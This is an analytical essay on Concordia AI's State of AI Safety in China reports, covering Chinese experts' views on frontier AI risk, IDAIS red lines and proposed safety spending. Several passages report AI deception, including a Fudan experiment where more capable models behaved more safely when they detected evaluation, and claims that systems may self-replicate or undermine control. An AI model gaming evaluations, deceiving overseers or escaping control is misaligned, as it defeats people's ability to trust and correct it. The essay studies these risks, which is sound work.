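# Chinese expert views on AI risk in Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports, 2023–2025

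## The reports and how they gather expert views

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes a series of reports called State of AI Safety in China, which covers Chinese law, diplomacy, technical research and company practice. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions also have a part on expert views, which records what prominent Chinese scientists, policy advisers and executives say in public about severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use in making weapons or a loss of human control over it. When the series began, outsiders knew little about these views. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) recalls that for most of the preceding five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fears of some leading Western researchers.

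### Concordia AI and its interests

The second edition of the series, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gives the fullest account of Concordia AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) write that Concordia advises on AI safety and governance within China, builds up a technical research community there, and promotes international cooperation. They state that it is not affiliated with any government or political group and takes no money from one. They also disclose that companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore have paid it consulting fees, but say that none of this work was related to the report.

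Money is probably a smaller issue than Concordia's cause and its work alongside many of the people it reports on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes that cause as including "global preparedness for catastrophic risks from frontier AI". Three Concordia staff, including its chief executive, Brian Tse, co-authored a survey of alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) with the computer scientists Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun, according to the late 2023 newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #4* (Concordia AI). Both men appear in the expert-views chapter six months later. Concordia also holds an expert post on the safety committee of China's main AI industry alliance. In 2025 it was a partner of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab in work on frontier risk, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers). It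 produced the 2026 framework with Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu AI, whose chief executive is another of the experts in the 2024 chapter. Concordia has contacts abroad too, and a delegation from it briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026).

Concordia AI also runs some of the events at which the experts speak. In December 2023 it chaired the frontier safety sub-forum of a governance conference that Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised, and in 2025 it hosted its own forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a large annual gathering in Shanghai, as its *Special Edition* notes. This makes some of the reports' evidence somewhat circular. The 2023 edition cited in-depth discussion at that year's conference of the Beijing Academy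 of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, as a sign that frontier risk had become a common topic, but Concordia AI had co-hosted that conference's full-day forum on safety and alignment.

Zhou, Ng and Tse argue that this involvement puts them in a "unique position" to understand the field, and an outsider would indeed miss a good deal. The quotations are public, so a reader of Chinese can check them. Concordia's position is more likely to affect which remarks it notices and how much prominence it gives them.

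### The editions

Concordia released the first edition on 23 October 2023, nine days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other attendees. It is about 160 pages long. Its survey of expert opinion goes back to 2016, when a few leading Chinese scientists were already voicing concern, so it provides a baseline for comparing later views.

The second edition, called the Spring 2024 report and dated 14 May 2024, is a 107-slide update. Its expert-views chapter is nine slides long and opens with a list of developments since October 2023.

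In January 2025 Concordia sent its newsletter subscribers a shorter review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025). The review follows the structure of the two reports but is not an edition of either. It is more explicit than the Spring 2024 report about how Concordia chose its experts.

The 2025 edition covers May 2024 to June 2025, so it came out in June 2025 at the earliest. The description of *China's AI Safety Evolution*, a podcast about this edition, lists five domains: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views and industry governance. It does not list public opinion, which had a chapter in both earlier editions. The January review and the 2025 edition overlap by more than half a year, but they are separate publications, so a remark in one may not appear in the other. Another edition, with an interactive companion website, followed in July 2026, according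 to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

### Frontier AI, and a word with two meanings

Zhou, Ng and Tse limit the Spring 2024 report to "frontier AI", a term they use much as the hosts of the Bletchley summit did. It covers highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems for dangerous fields, such as AI for bioengineering. A chart in the report sorts systems by generality and potential harm. As of May 2024, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 counted as frontier models, but GPT-3 did not. The report also excluded AlphaGo and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's programs for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow, low-risk systems.

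The State of AI Safety in China reports exclude lethal autonomous weapons to keep to non-military risks. They also exclude most of what English speakers call AI security, namely protecting a model's weights from theft, protecting its data, and guarding the buildings where developers train it. They do include two borderline topics: the use of AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological or chemical weapons, and how well models withstand deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. The chapter therefore omits experts who worry mainly about leaked data or military drones.

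The boundary between AI safety and AI security is hard to apply to Chinese sources because Chinese has one term, 人工智能安全, for both. The last two characters, *anquan*, can mean safety (preventing harm that AI causes) or security (protecting AI systems from attack). In political contexts, the word also covers national security and the control of sensitive content.

The choice of translation can change how English readers understand a policy. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Communist Party leaders set economic and social policy roughly every five years, called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of artificial intelligence. The party's official English version uses "safety", but Concordia AI points out that official translators had used "security" in some earlier documents. If they had done so again, English readers would probably have thought the sentence was about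 hackers or censorship. With "safety", the same Chinese sentence looks like a response to the scientists' warnings.

Sheehan interpreted the clause from its context. It appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and a call for stronger cybersecurity, while the party's concerns about AI-generated content come up briefly in a different section. He concluded that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. A follow-up official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but did not explicitly mention frontier risks, whereas an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". The meaning of the clause is therefore only partly clear, even with an official translation and published commentary.

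Concordia translates *anquan* as "safety/security" wherever the sense is ambiguous, which acknowledges the ambiguity but leaves readers to resolve it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western researchers against believing that Chinese views of safety are converging with theirs. Concordia's Spring 2024 report offers some support for this warning. A national standard on generative AI from February 2024 mentions long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but Zhou, Ng and Tse found no concrete measures against them; most of the text concerns the content of training data and of the models' answers. A statement that names a specific danger is therefore much better evidence of an expert's views than a call for more *anquan*, which means little by itself.

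### How a statement gets into the chapter

The Spring 2024 report does not define "expert". Its technical chapter has stricter rules, listing a research group only if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, the usual place for senior researchers, on at least three papers about frontier safety. The expert chapter relies on people's standing, describing them as "influential", "leading" or "top". It names eleven, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Gao Wen and the head of a university centre for biosafety.

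Several statements in that chapter come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint declarations. Others come from newspapers under party bodies, a speech to delegates of a national political advisory body, and publications by researchers at government think tanks. By January 2025, Concordia AI was choosing sources more systematically. It named four platforms: major Chinese AI conferences, international dialogues, state media, and the publications of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It chose them for their prominence and their influence on government policy. It considered only conferences that had the backing of central ministries and focused on AI or on science and technology. Three met these criteria: WAIC, the World Internet Conference and the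 Zhongguancun Forum. BAAI's conference, which had been very important to the 2023 edition, was not among them.

The reports sort expert views in different ways. The Spring 2024 chapter has four headings: agreement with foreign experts, minimum funding for safety research, AI and biological security, and discussion in party venues. The first three are subjects and the fourth is a type of venue, so an article on biological risk in a party newspaper could have gone under either of the last two. The January 2025 review sorts by platform instead, so readers can't compare the two to see what grew and what shrank.

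The reports mostly place remarks by serving officials outside their coverage of expert views. The chapter on international governance includes Premier Li Qiang's comments on AI at Davos in January 2024 and comments by the foreign minister, Wang Yi. The chapter on domestic governance includes an essay by the science minister and an article in which an engineer attached to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raised loss of control as a possible threat to humanity's existence. The content of that article fits better with the scientists' warnings.

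The division between expert views and other topics is unclear in other places too. Papers from CAICT appear in both the governance and the expert chapters of the Spring 2024 report. Concordia AI also changed where it put company leaders. In May 2024 the expert chapter included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and a senior vice president of Ant Group, a financial technology company, but the January 2025 review put the heads of four start-ups under "lab governance". Concordia AI explains that companies disclose so little about their internal safety practices that it looked at their leaders' public views instead. Someone who read only the expert sections might wrongly conclude that executives had stopped speaking publicly in 2024.

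### What a log of statements can show

The Spring 2024 chapter lists new statements since the previous edition. It can establish who said what, when and to which audience, which is useful because Chinese experts' views had been obscure abroad. It can also show that experts have taken up a new subject. Zhou, Ng and Tse report, for example, that several experts had begun to write about AI and biological security "for the first time". Such claims are somewhat weaker than the quotations because they depend on how thoroughly Concordia had searched the earlier years.

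The log does not track how individuals' views change. Nobody went back to the people in the 2023 edition to ask whether they still held the same opinion. If Kai-Fu Lee appears in one edition but not the next, he may have changed his mind, repeated himself, or spent the year talking about something else. A list can also shrink because of how it was compiled. The technical chapter's list of safety research groups fell from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024, even though Concordia saw interest rising, because Concordia had raised the bar for inclusion and merged two entries.

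The reports log experts' statements, so they can't show what proportion of Chinese experts hold a given view. The selection of experts matters most here, because choosing those who are worried can make concern look more common than it is. In January 2025 Concordia AI said that its section on expert views "focuses on experts who expressed concerns about frontier AI safety risks", and acknowledged that others in China see things differently. There is evidence that many experts are not worried. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) attributes concern about existential risk to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars, and the Spring 2024 report itself refers to a "small but influential group" behind the joint statements with foreign scientists. Concordia's newsletter, in *AI Safety in China #24*, summarised a report by a major state-affiliated think tank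 that ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The wider public may be even less concerned: The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes warnings of an AI doomsday as remote and distinctly Western to many people in China.

Concordia says it made this choice because data and space were limited. That explains why the sample is small, but not why it leans one way. A better defence is that Concordia chose the platforms for their influence on policy. Sheehan notes that academics in China tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and often carry more weight in policy debates than American academics do. A worried minority of influential people could therefore matter more than an unworried majority. But influential people who are not worried, or not yet worried, could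 matter for the same reason.

For example, Sheehan reports that at WAIC in July 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen described artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, as a distant possibility. Concordia AI picks out Yao's and Zhou's speeches as notable, but not Gao's. Gao does take the danger seriously, and the Spring 2024 chapter includes his warnings, but a search for expressions of concern tends to miss doubts like his about how soon AGI will arrive.

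A good survey of Chinese AI researchers would avoid the problem. The 2023 edition found only poor ones, with few participants and loosely worded questions. One survey of AI scholars and members of the public suggested that both groups saw an existential risk in AGI but still wanted China to develop it.

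## The dangers the experts describe

The respondents in that survey could fear AGI and still want it built without contradicting themselves. They may have thought a catastrophe was possible but unlikely, or far enough off for scientists to prevent it. Concordia guessed in its 2023 report that they thought the risks were controllable. Likewise, an expert who warns that AI could cause human extinction has not said how likely that is, and one who thinks it likely may still believe that governments have more urgent problems this year.

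### Early worries and a 2021 paper on AGI

The scientists who voiced concern in 2016 were exceptions, according to the 2023 edition. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, though not enough for WAIC or the BAAI conference to hold a dedicated discussion. Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the Spring 2024 report, said on a podcast also titled *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion "really took off" in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

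The dates in this paragraph are approximate. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led BAAI, published a newspaper article in January 2015 on whether people could build a "super brain". Slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) quote his response to an open letter on AI signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He expected "this" to happen within 15 to 30 years, "optimistically speaking", which sounds more like a forecast than a warning. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ding translated it into English in *The Bostrom of China?*, before GPT-3 existed.

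GPT-3 may have widened the discussion, but it did not start it. Some of the academic work from 2020 was probably not influenced by the model either. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), treated human-level "strong AI" as the major risk of the future and argued that ethical codes and companies' self-regulation would largely fail to contain it. Wang submitted the paper on 13 June 2020, about two weeks after OpenAI described GPT-3.

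Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun are the last two of seven authors on a paper that makes a fuller argument, published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in June 2021. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) says that people might face significant risks once AGI arrives, and traces those risks to three sources: people cannot interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and an AGI might develop an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. It proposes assessing a system by its ability, motivation and behaviour. Separating these makes sense because a powerful system with no motive to harm anyone is a different problem from a hostile but weak one.

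The paper draws heavily on Western work. Liu and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. One of their remedies, choosing an AGI's motivations in advance, is an idea Bostrom develops in his book as "motivation selection". They also cite a 2018 Chinese debate in a computing society's magazine, in which the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua wrote an article on AGI and Huang replied in the next issue. Their other references include a statistical study of rocket launch failures and a legal paper on high-frequency trading.

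The paper classifies dangers and proposes countermeasures but doesn't estimate how likely any of the dangers are. Its appeal to consciousness is the weakest part, since a system could escape control by pursuing a badly chosen goal without being conscious. The paper also notes that Chinese universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI, which fits Concordia's description of AGI security as a minority concern at the time.

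### Extinction warnings in 2023

Two open letters from American nonprofits gave Chinese experts an occasion to take a public position. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation, and called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

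The 2023 edition's summary reports that multiple Chinese experts signed the letters. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who advises the science ministry on AI governance, signed the May statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. So did Zhang Ya-Qin, a dean at Tsinghua and former president of Baidu. The March letter called for immediate action, so signing it implies a belief that the danger was urgent. The May statement gives no probability or date and proposes no specific measure, so people with very different expectations could sign it.

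Zeng went into more detail in July 2023 at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, where he said that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes him as placing this risk in both the short term and the long term. He argued that the long-term risk exists because people have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution may take decades.

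In the same speech Zeng doubted that generative AI is intelligent, because he believes such models lack real understanding. This is compatible with his long-term argument, which concerns much more advanced systems, and a program can do damage without understanding what it does. But anyone who doubts that current models are intelligent needs to explain separately how AI could cause extinction soon. His remark about decades gives a different reason for urgency, because if a solution takes that long to find, researchers need to start well before the danger is close.

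Others were more guarded that summer. In May 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke mostly about the benefits of large models at the Zhongguancun Forum, but also called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to loss of control by the head of a major Chinese technology company. At BAAI's conference in June, Huang Tiejun discussed how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. He argued that scientists knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

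### AI and biological weapons

The Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* added a danger that does not depend on AGI, namely that AI could make it easier to cause biological harm. The edition cites three sources, whose claims vary considerably in strength.

Zhang Weiwen, the director of Tianjin University's centre for biosafety research, said in October 2023 that it was important to train people to manage the risks of combining AI with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts. The statement does not describe how an attack or accident would happen.

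A more detailed account came on 26 January 2024 in an article by Zhang Ruiqing, a researcher at the Development Research Center, a think tank under China's cabinet, the State Council. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*, Zhang distinguishes between the risks of large language models and those of biological design tools. Large language models make specialist knowledge more accessible, which lowers the barrier for people without training. They could also help users screen quickly for toxic molecules and identify routes to a bioweapon. Biological design tools, which help scientists design new biological molecules, could increase the harm from a successful attack. They may be able to produce dangerous substances without relying on the ones that governments already control.

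The third source is a CAICT report that cited the interim report of a UN advisory body on AI, including its references to chemical and biological risks. The citation shows that CAICT's researchers thought these risks worth mentioning, but it is little evidence of their own assessment.

Zhou, Ng and Tse call these discussions "nascent", which seems right. Their claim that several experts had begun to write about the subject for the first time needs some qualification. Two months earlier, Concordia AI had noted that Chinese research bodies had discussed AI and biosecurity when describing global trends. The new development was a Chinese policy researcher's in-depth account of the mechanism.

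The warnings soon became more direct. According to Concordia AI's January 2025 review, CAICT published four reports between September and December 2024 that addressed frontier risks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned explicitly of such misuse at WAIC in July 2025. In late 2025 Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argued that models stripped of their safeguards could help terrorists obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. In Concordia's accounts, none of them estimated how likely an attack is.

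### Models that deceive or improve themselves

In June 2024 the heads of four Chinese start-ups that build large language models discussed safety at BAAI's conference. Baichuan Intelligence's chief executive compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot AI's chief executive mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". The head of ModelBest discussed the risks of giving ordinary users access to models and of putting models in robots. Zhipu AI's chief executive noted that his company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge by AI developers.

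Concordia AI presents these remarks as evidence that company leaders increasingly acknowledge frontier risks. That is true of Baichuan and Moonshot, but ModelBest's concern was closer to ordinary product safety, and Zhipu's chief executive was describing his company's good conduct. Even the comparison with nuclear bombs is about how bad the outcome could be, and doesn't show whether the speaker thought extinction was likely.

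State media raised related concerns in 2024, mostly about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, the news agency Xinhua published an article on agents that deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape control. In November, an expert essay in the *People's Daily* described more familiar risks, such as agents manipulating users' emotions or setting off a stock market crash by interacting with one another in unpredictable ways.

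Deception then became a prominent theme. In remarks that MIRI quotes, Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they are sufficiently intelligent, and called for attention to existential risks. That November he and 58 others, including Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, published a survey of the subject. *AI Deception* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system, and describes it as having already gone from a speculative concern to an "empirically demonstrated risk". Two Concordia staff contributed to this survey too, so it isn't fully independent of the organisation that tracks these views.

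An experiment at Fudan University gives Yao's prediction some support. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), the researchers put models in situations that hinted or stated outright that they were being evaluated, then searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. More capable models were more likely to change their behaviour to appear safer. This is evidence that one kind of deception already occurs and increases with ability, but it is far from showing that a model would deceive people to take control from them.

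Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, said at WAIC in July 2025 that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. Once it controls its own training, he argued, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps build a better system, which is then better at building the next one. People may no longer be able to check each step before the next begins. Zheng added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight.

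Zheng's warning took up one slide of his talk, and Concordia AI says only that he "appeared" to voice concern about loss of control. He had not spoken publicly on frontier AI safety before. The idea was older in China. The 2023 edition quotes a 2019 white paper in which the national standards committee TC260 worried that autonomy could lead to algorithmic "self-improvement". Concordia released its 2025 edition at the same conference where Zheng spoke, but his speech fell after the period it covers, so it is recorded in the newsletter instead.

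Days before Zheng spoke, Chinese and foreign scientists, including Yao, had met in Shanghai for the fourth IDAIS meeting. In their earlier statements they had placed most of the danger in the future, but in this one they said that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Of all the statements from these years, it comes closest to combining the three claims, because it describes a possible catastrophe, offers present behaviour as evidence for it, and calls for action.

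### How likely, and how soon?

Some Chinese scholars object to how experts frame the danger. According to an article from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS), nobody can prove whether the greatest risk from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something nobody has thought of yet. The article argues that this uncertainty turns risk assessment into strategic manoeuvring, and that the American emphasis on "existential risks" presents American technology companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it.

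The objection has some force, because the 2021 paper did borrow much of its framework from Western authors. But the objection is about who gains from a description of the risk, and the description could still be accurate. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) finds that even scholars who take superintelligence seriously disagree about what is at stake. Philosophers, social scientists and natural scientists each have their own concept of it.

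CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority in a report published on 24 November 2025. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Dangers that are serious, likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Chatbots that leak data in certain industries get medium priority, because the harm is fairly small but likely. CAICT accepts that losing control of AGI would cause very severe harm, but it ranks this risk and AGI self-awareness lower because it considers them unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for both.

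This is a reasonable way to allocate a regulator's time, but the ranking depends on how much weight severity gets. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, far more harm than most data leaks will cause. The ranking also assumes that a distant danger can wait. Zeng argued at the UN that it can't if the remedy takes decades to find. Yao disputes that the danger is distant. He told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Yao and CAICT could both be responding sincerely to the same evidence but differ in their forecasts and in how long they think safety research takes.

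CAICT's idea of the danger is also somewhat muddled. Its report treats self-awareness as a frontier risk and cites a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language, which is poor evidence of self-awareness because computers routinely exchange data in forms that people can't read. CAICT did measure the risk of cyberattacks by testing 15 open-source coding models, and people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's head had publicly warned about them four months earlier.

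The rules that companies have to follow also focus more on present harms. According to Concordia AI, the national standards finalized in April 2025 grew out of the February 2024 standard but omit its long-term risks, which also included malware and biological and chemical weapons. They list 31 risks for companies to test for, including discrimination and violations of "core socialist values".

By contrast, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in an advisory framework that TC260 released in September 2025, two months before CAICT's ranking. A year later, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator itself had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

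## The limits and safeguards the experts propose

Many of the early Chinese warnings about AI named risks without telling developers what to do about them. From late 2023, some of the people who gave those warnings called for spending targets, independent audits and a list of things that no AI system should be able to do.

### Bottom-line thinking

The 2023 edition highlights 底线思维, or "bottom-line thinking", a Chinese policy idea of preparing for the worst case. Concordia's executive summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), attributes the idea to "several leading experts" without naming them and compares it to the precautionary principle in EU policymaking. China's ambassador to the UN used similar language in July 2023, calling safety "the bottom line that must be upheld", Concordia AI reported.

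According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, said in March 2024 that countries should agree on bottom lines together, because they have an obvious common interest in not losing control of AI, and handle the ordinary risks of AI use at home. His model was the global safety rules for civil aviation. Those rules owe a lot to investigations of past crashes, though, and nobody wants to rely on accidents to learn how to prevent loss of control.

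A developer who applies bottom-line thinking decides in advance which outcomes would be unacceptable and prepares for them even if they are unlikely. Regulators could apply it by requiring permits. In August 2023 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published a draft AI law with a "negative list" of activities that would need government approval before anyone developed or released the product. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentary on the draft, notes that the drafters wanted to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Another group of legal scholars left the negative list out of its own draft in March 2024 and exempted free open-source models from the law altogether, but it still wanted developers to register "critical" systems and test them every year.

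Bottom-line thinking resembles the precautionary principle in its reasoning, since both justify acting before anyone has proved that harm will occur. They are less alike in their legal consequences. The EU's treaties include the precautionary principle, and European courts review decisions that rely on it, while bottom-line thinking is closer to an attitude that officials and scholars bring to a problem. By itself, it doesn't settle where the line is or who has to prove that a system hasn't crossed it.

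### From Ditchley to Beijing

The IDAIS scientists began to answer those questions at their first meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened it with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, also signed the joint statement. The statement came out on 31 October, eight days after Concordia's first edition, so it appears in the Spring 2024 report.

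*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the full text of the proposals. The scientists wanted governments to register models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine developers' security and the safety of their models. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Shutting down every copy would be very hard if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

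In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades. The Chinese version is slightly firmer because it uses 将 ("will") instead of "may", though a risk is only a possibility in either case.

The Ditchley statement does not list the red lines. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines as follows:

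- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to replicate itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
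- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross the other four lines.

Thirteen Chinese experts signed the statement. Besides the four from Ditchley, they were Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, the investor Edward Tian, and three people from AI companies: Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Tian Tian of RealAI, and Li Hang of ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity. Concordia AI thought Zhang's and Li's signatures were notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks, but pointed out that the statement does not commit their companies to anything.

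### What would count as crossing a line?

A language model is a set of files, so testers can check for autonomous replication by looking for a copy on another machine. This makes it seem the easiest of the five to test. But an AI agent's ability to copy itself depends on passwords and permissions as well as on the model, so whether the same model crosses the line could depend on how careful the company running it is.

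Compliance with the rule is also hard to test. The rule covers what a system is *able* to do, so a model that never tries to escape could still break it. To find out whether a model can escape, researchers have to tell it to try, which arguably gives it the human approval the rule requires. A sensible regulator would ignore that technicality and treat a successful escape in a test as a warning. Self-improvement is harder to deal with. Taken literally, the rule requires both human approval *and* assistance, so a company would break it if its staff approved a training run and then left an AI system to design and carry it out alone. It is unclear whether reading a progress report would count as assistance.

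The Beijing statement is clearer about the burden of proof, requiring developers to show, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments would register powerful models and large training runs, and countries would need to pass an international audit of their regulations to keep access to global markets. The audit would not examine the models themselves, and the statement does not repeat Ditchley's call for independent audits of developers, so a company might be left to assess its own systems unless its national regulator required more.

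### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with this weakness. Its organisers say in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that it focused on ways to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that suggest a model may be getting close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to persuade the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

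The Venice statement also calls for outside auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. It calls on governments to prepare for emergencies with incident reports and contingency plans, and to fund methods for checking claims made by developers and, eventually, by other countries. One possible method is to build monitoring mechanisms into AI chips. Such checks matter for any agreement between China and the United States, since neither is likely to limit its own companies based only on the other's promises.

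*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the series, lists Zhipu chief scientist Tang Jie and two researchers from Shanghai AI Lab among the Venice signatories, but not Zhang Peng or Li Hang.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which came just too late for the 2025 edition, calls on developers to test their models thoroughly and keep monitoring them after release. It also calls for research into systems that are safe by design, and for "global verifiable red lines" on actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing red lines concerned abilities instead. Actions are easier to verify than abilities, but the damage may have begun by the time anyone observes them. A model that behaves better when it detects a test, as some did in the Fudan experiment, may also comply with a red line on actions only when it is being observed.

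IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu and Xue among the Shanghai signatories, together with a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun and two CAICT staff, one of whom, Wei Kai, directs its AI institute. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority. This suggests that the two signatories' views were not shared across the institution, although someone could consistently support red lines and rank the risk this way, because agreeing on red lines takes years and is best started early. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a fifth meeting and declaration in London.

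### How much to spend on safety

The Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* treats minimum spending on safety as a new subject, previously "essentially absent" from Chinese discussion. The highest proposed minimum, one-third, appears in the Ditchley and Beijing statements and in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an October 2023 article by 24 authors. Concordia AI noted that they included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. Individual experts have usually asked for less.

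| Source of the figure | Share | Share of what | Spent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | At least one-third | Developers' AI research and development (R&D), with governments to match the proportion | Safety; governments would also fund governance research |
| "Managing AI Risks", October 2023 | At least one-third | AI R&D budgets of large technology companies and public funders | Safety and ethics |
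| Ni Xingjun of Ant Group, December 2023 | Nearly 20% (claimed, not proposed) | Technical staff working on large models | Ethics |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | At least one-third | AI R&D budgets of developers and government funders | Safety |
| Zhang Hongjiang, March 2024 | At least 10 or 15% | AI R&D | Safety and security |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, July 2024 | 10% | AI R&D "efforts" | Safety and security |

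The Spring 2024 edition groups Kai-Fu Lee with the two Zhangs as supporters of a minimum between 10 and 20 per cent, in "staff or funding". Lee proposed one-fifth of researchers, according to the news outlet Sixth Tone.

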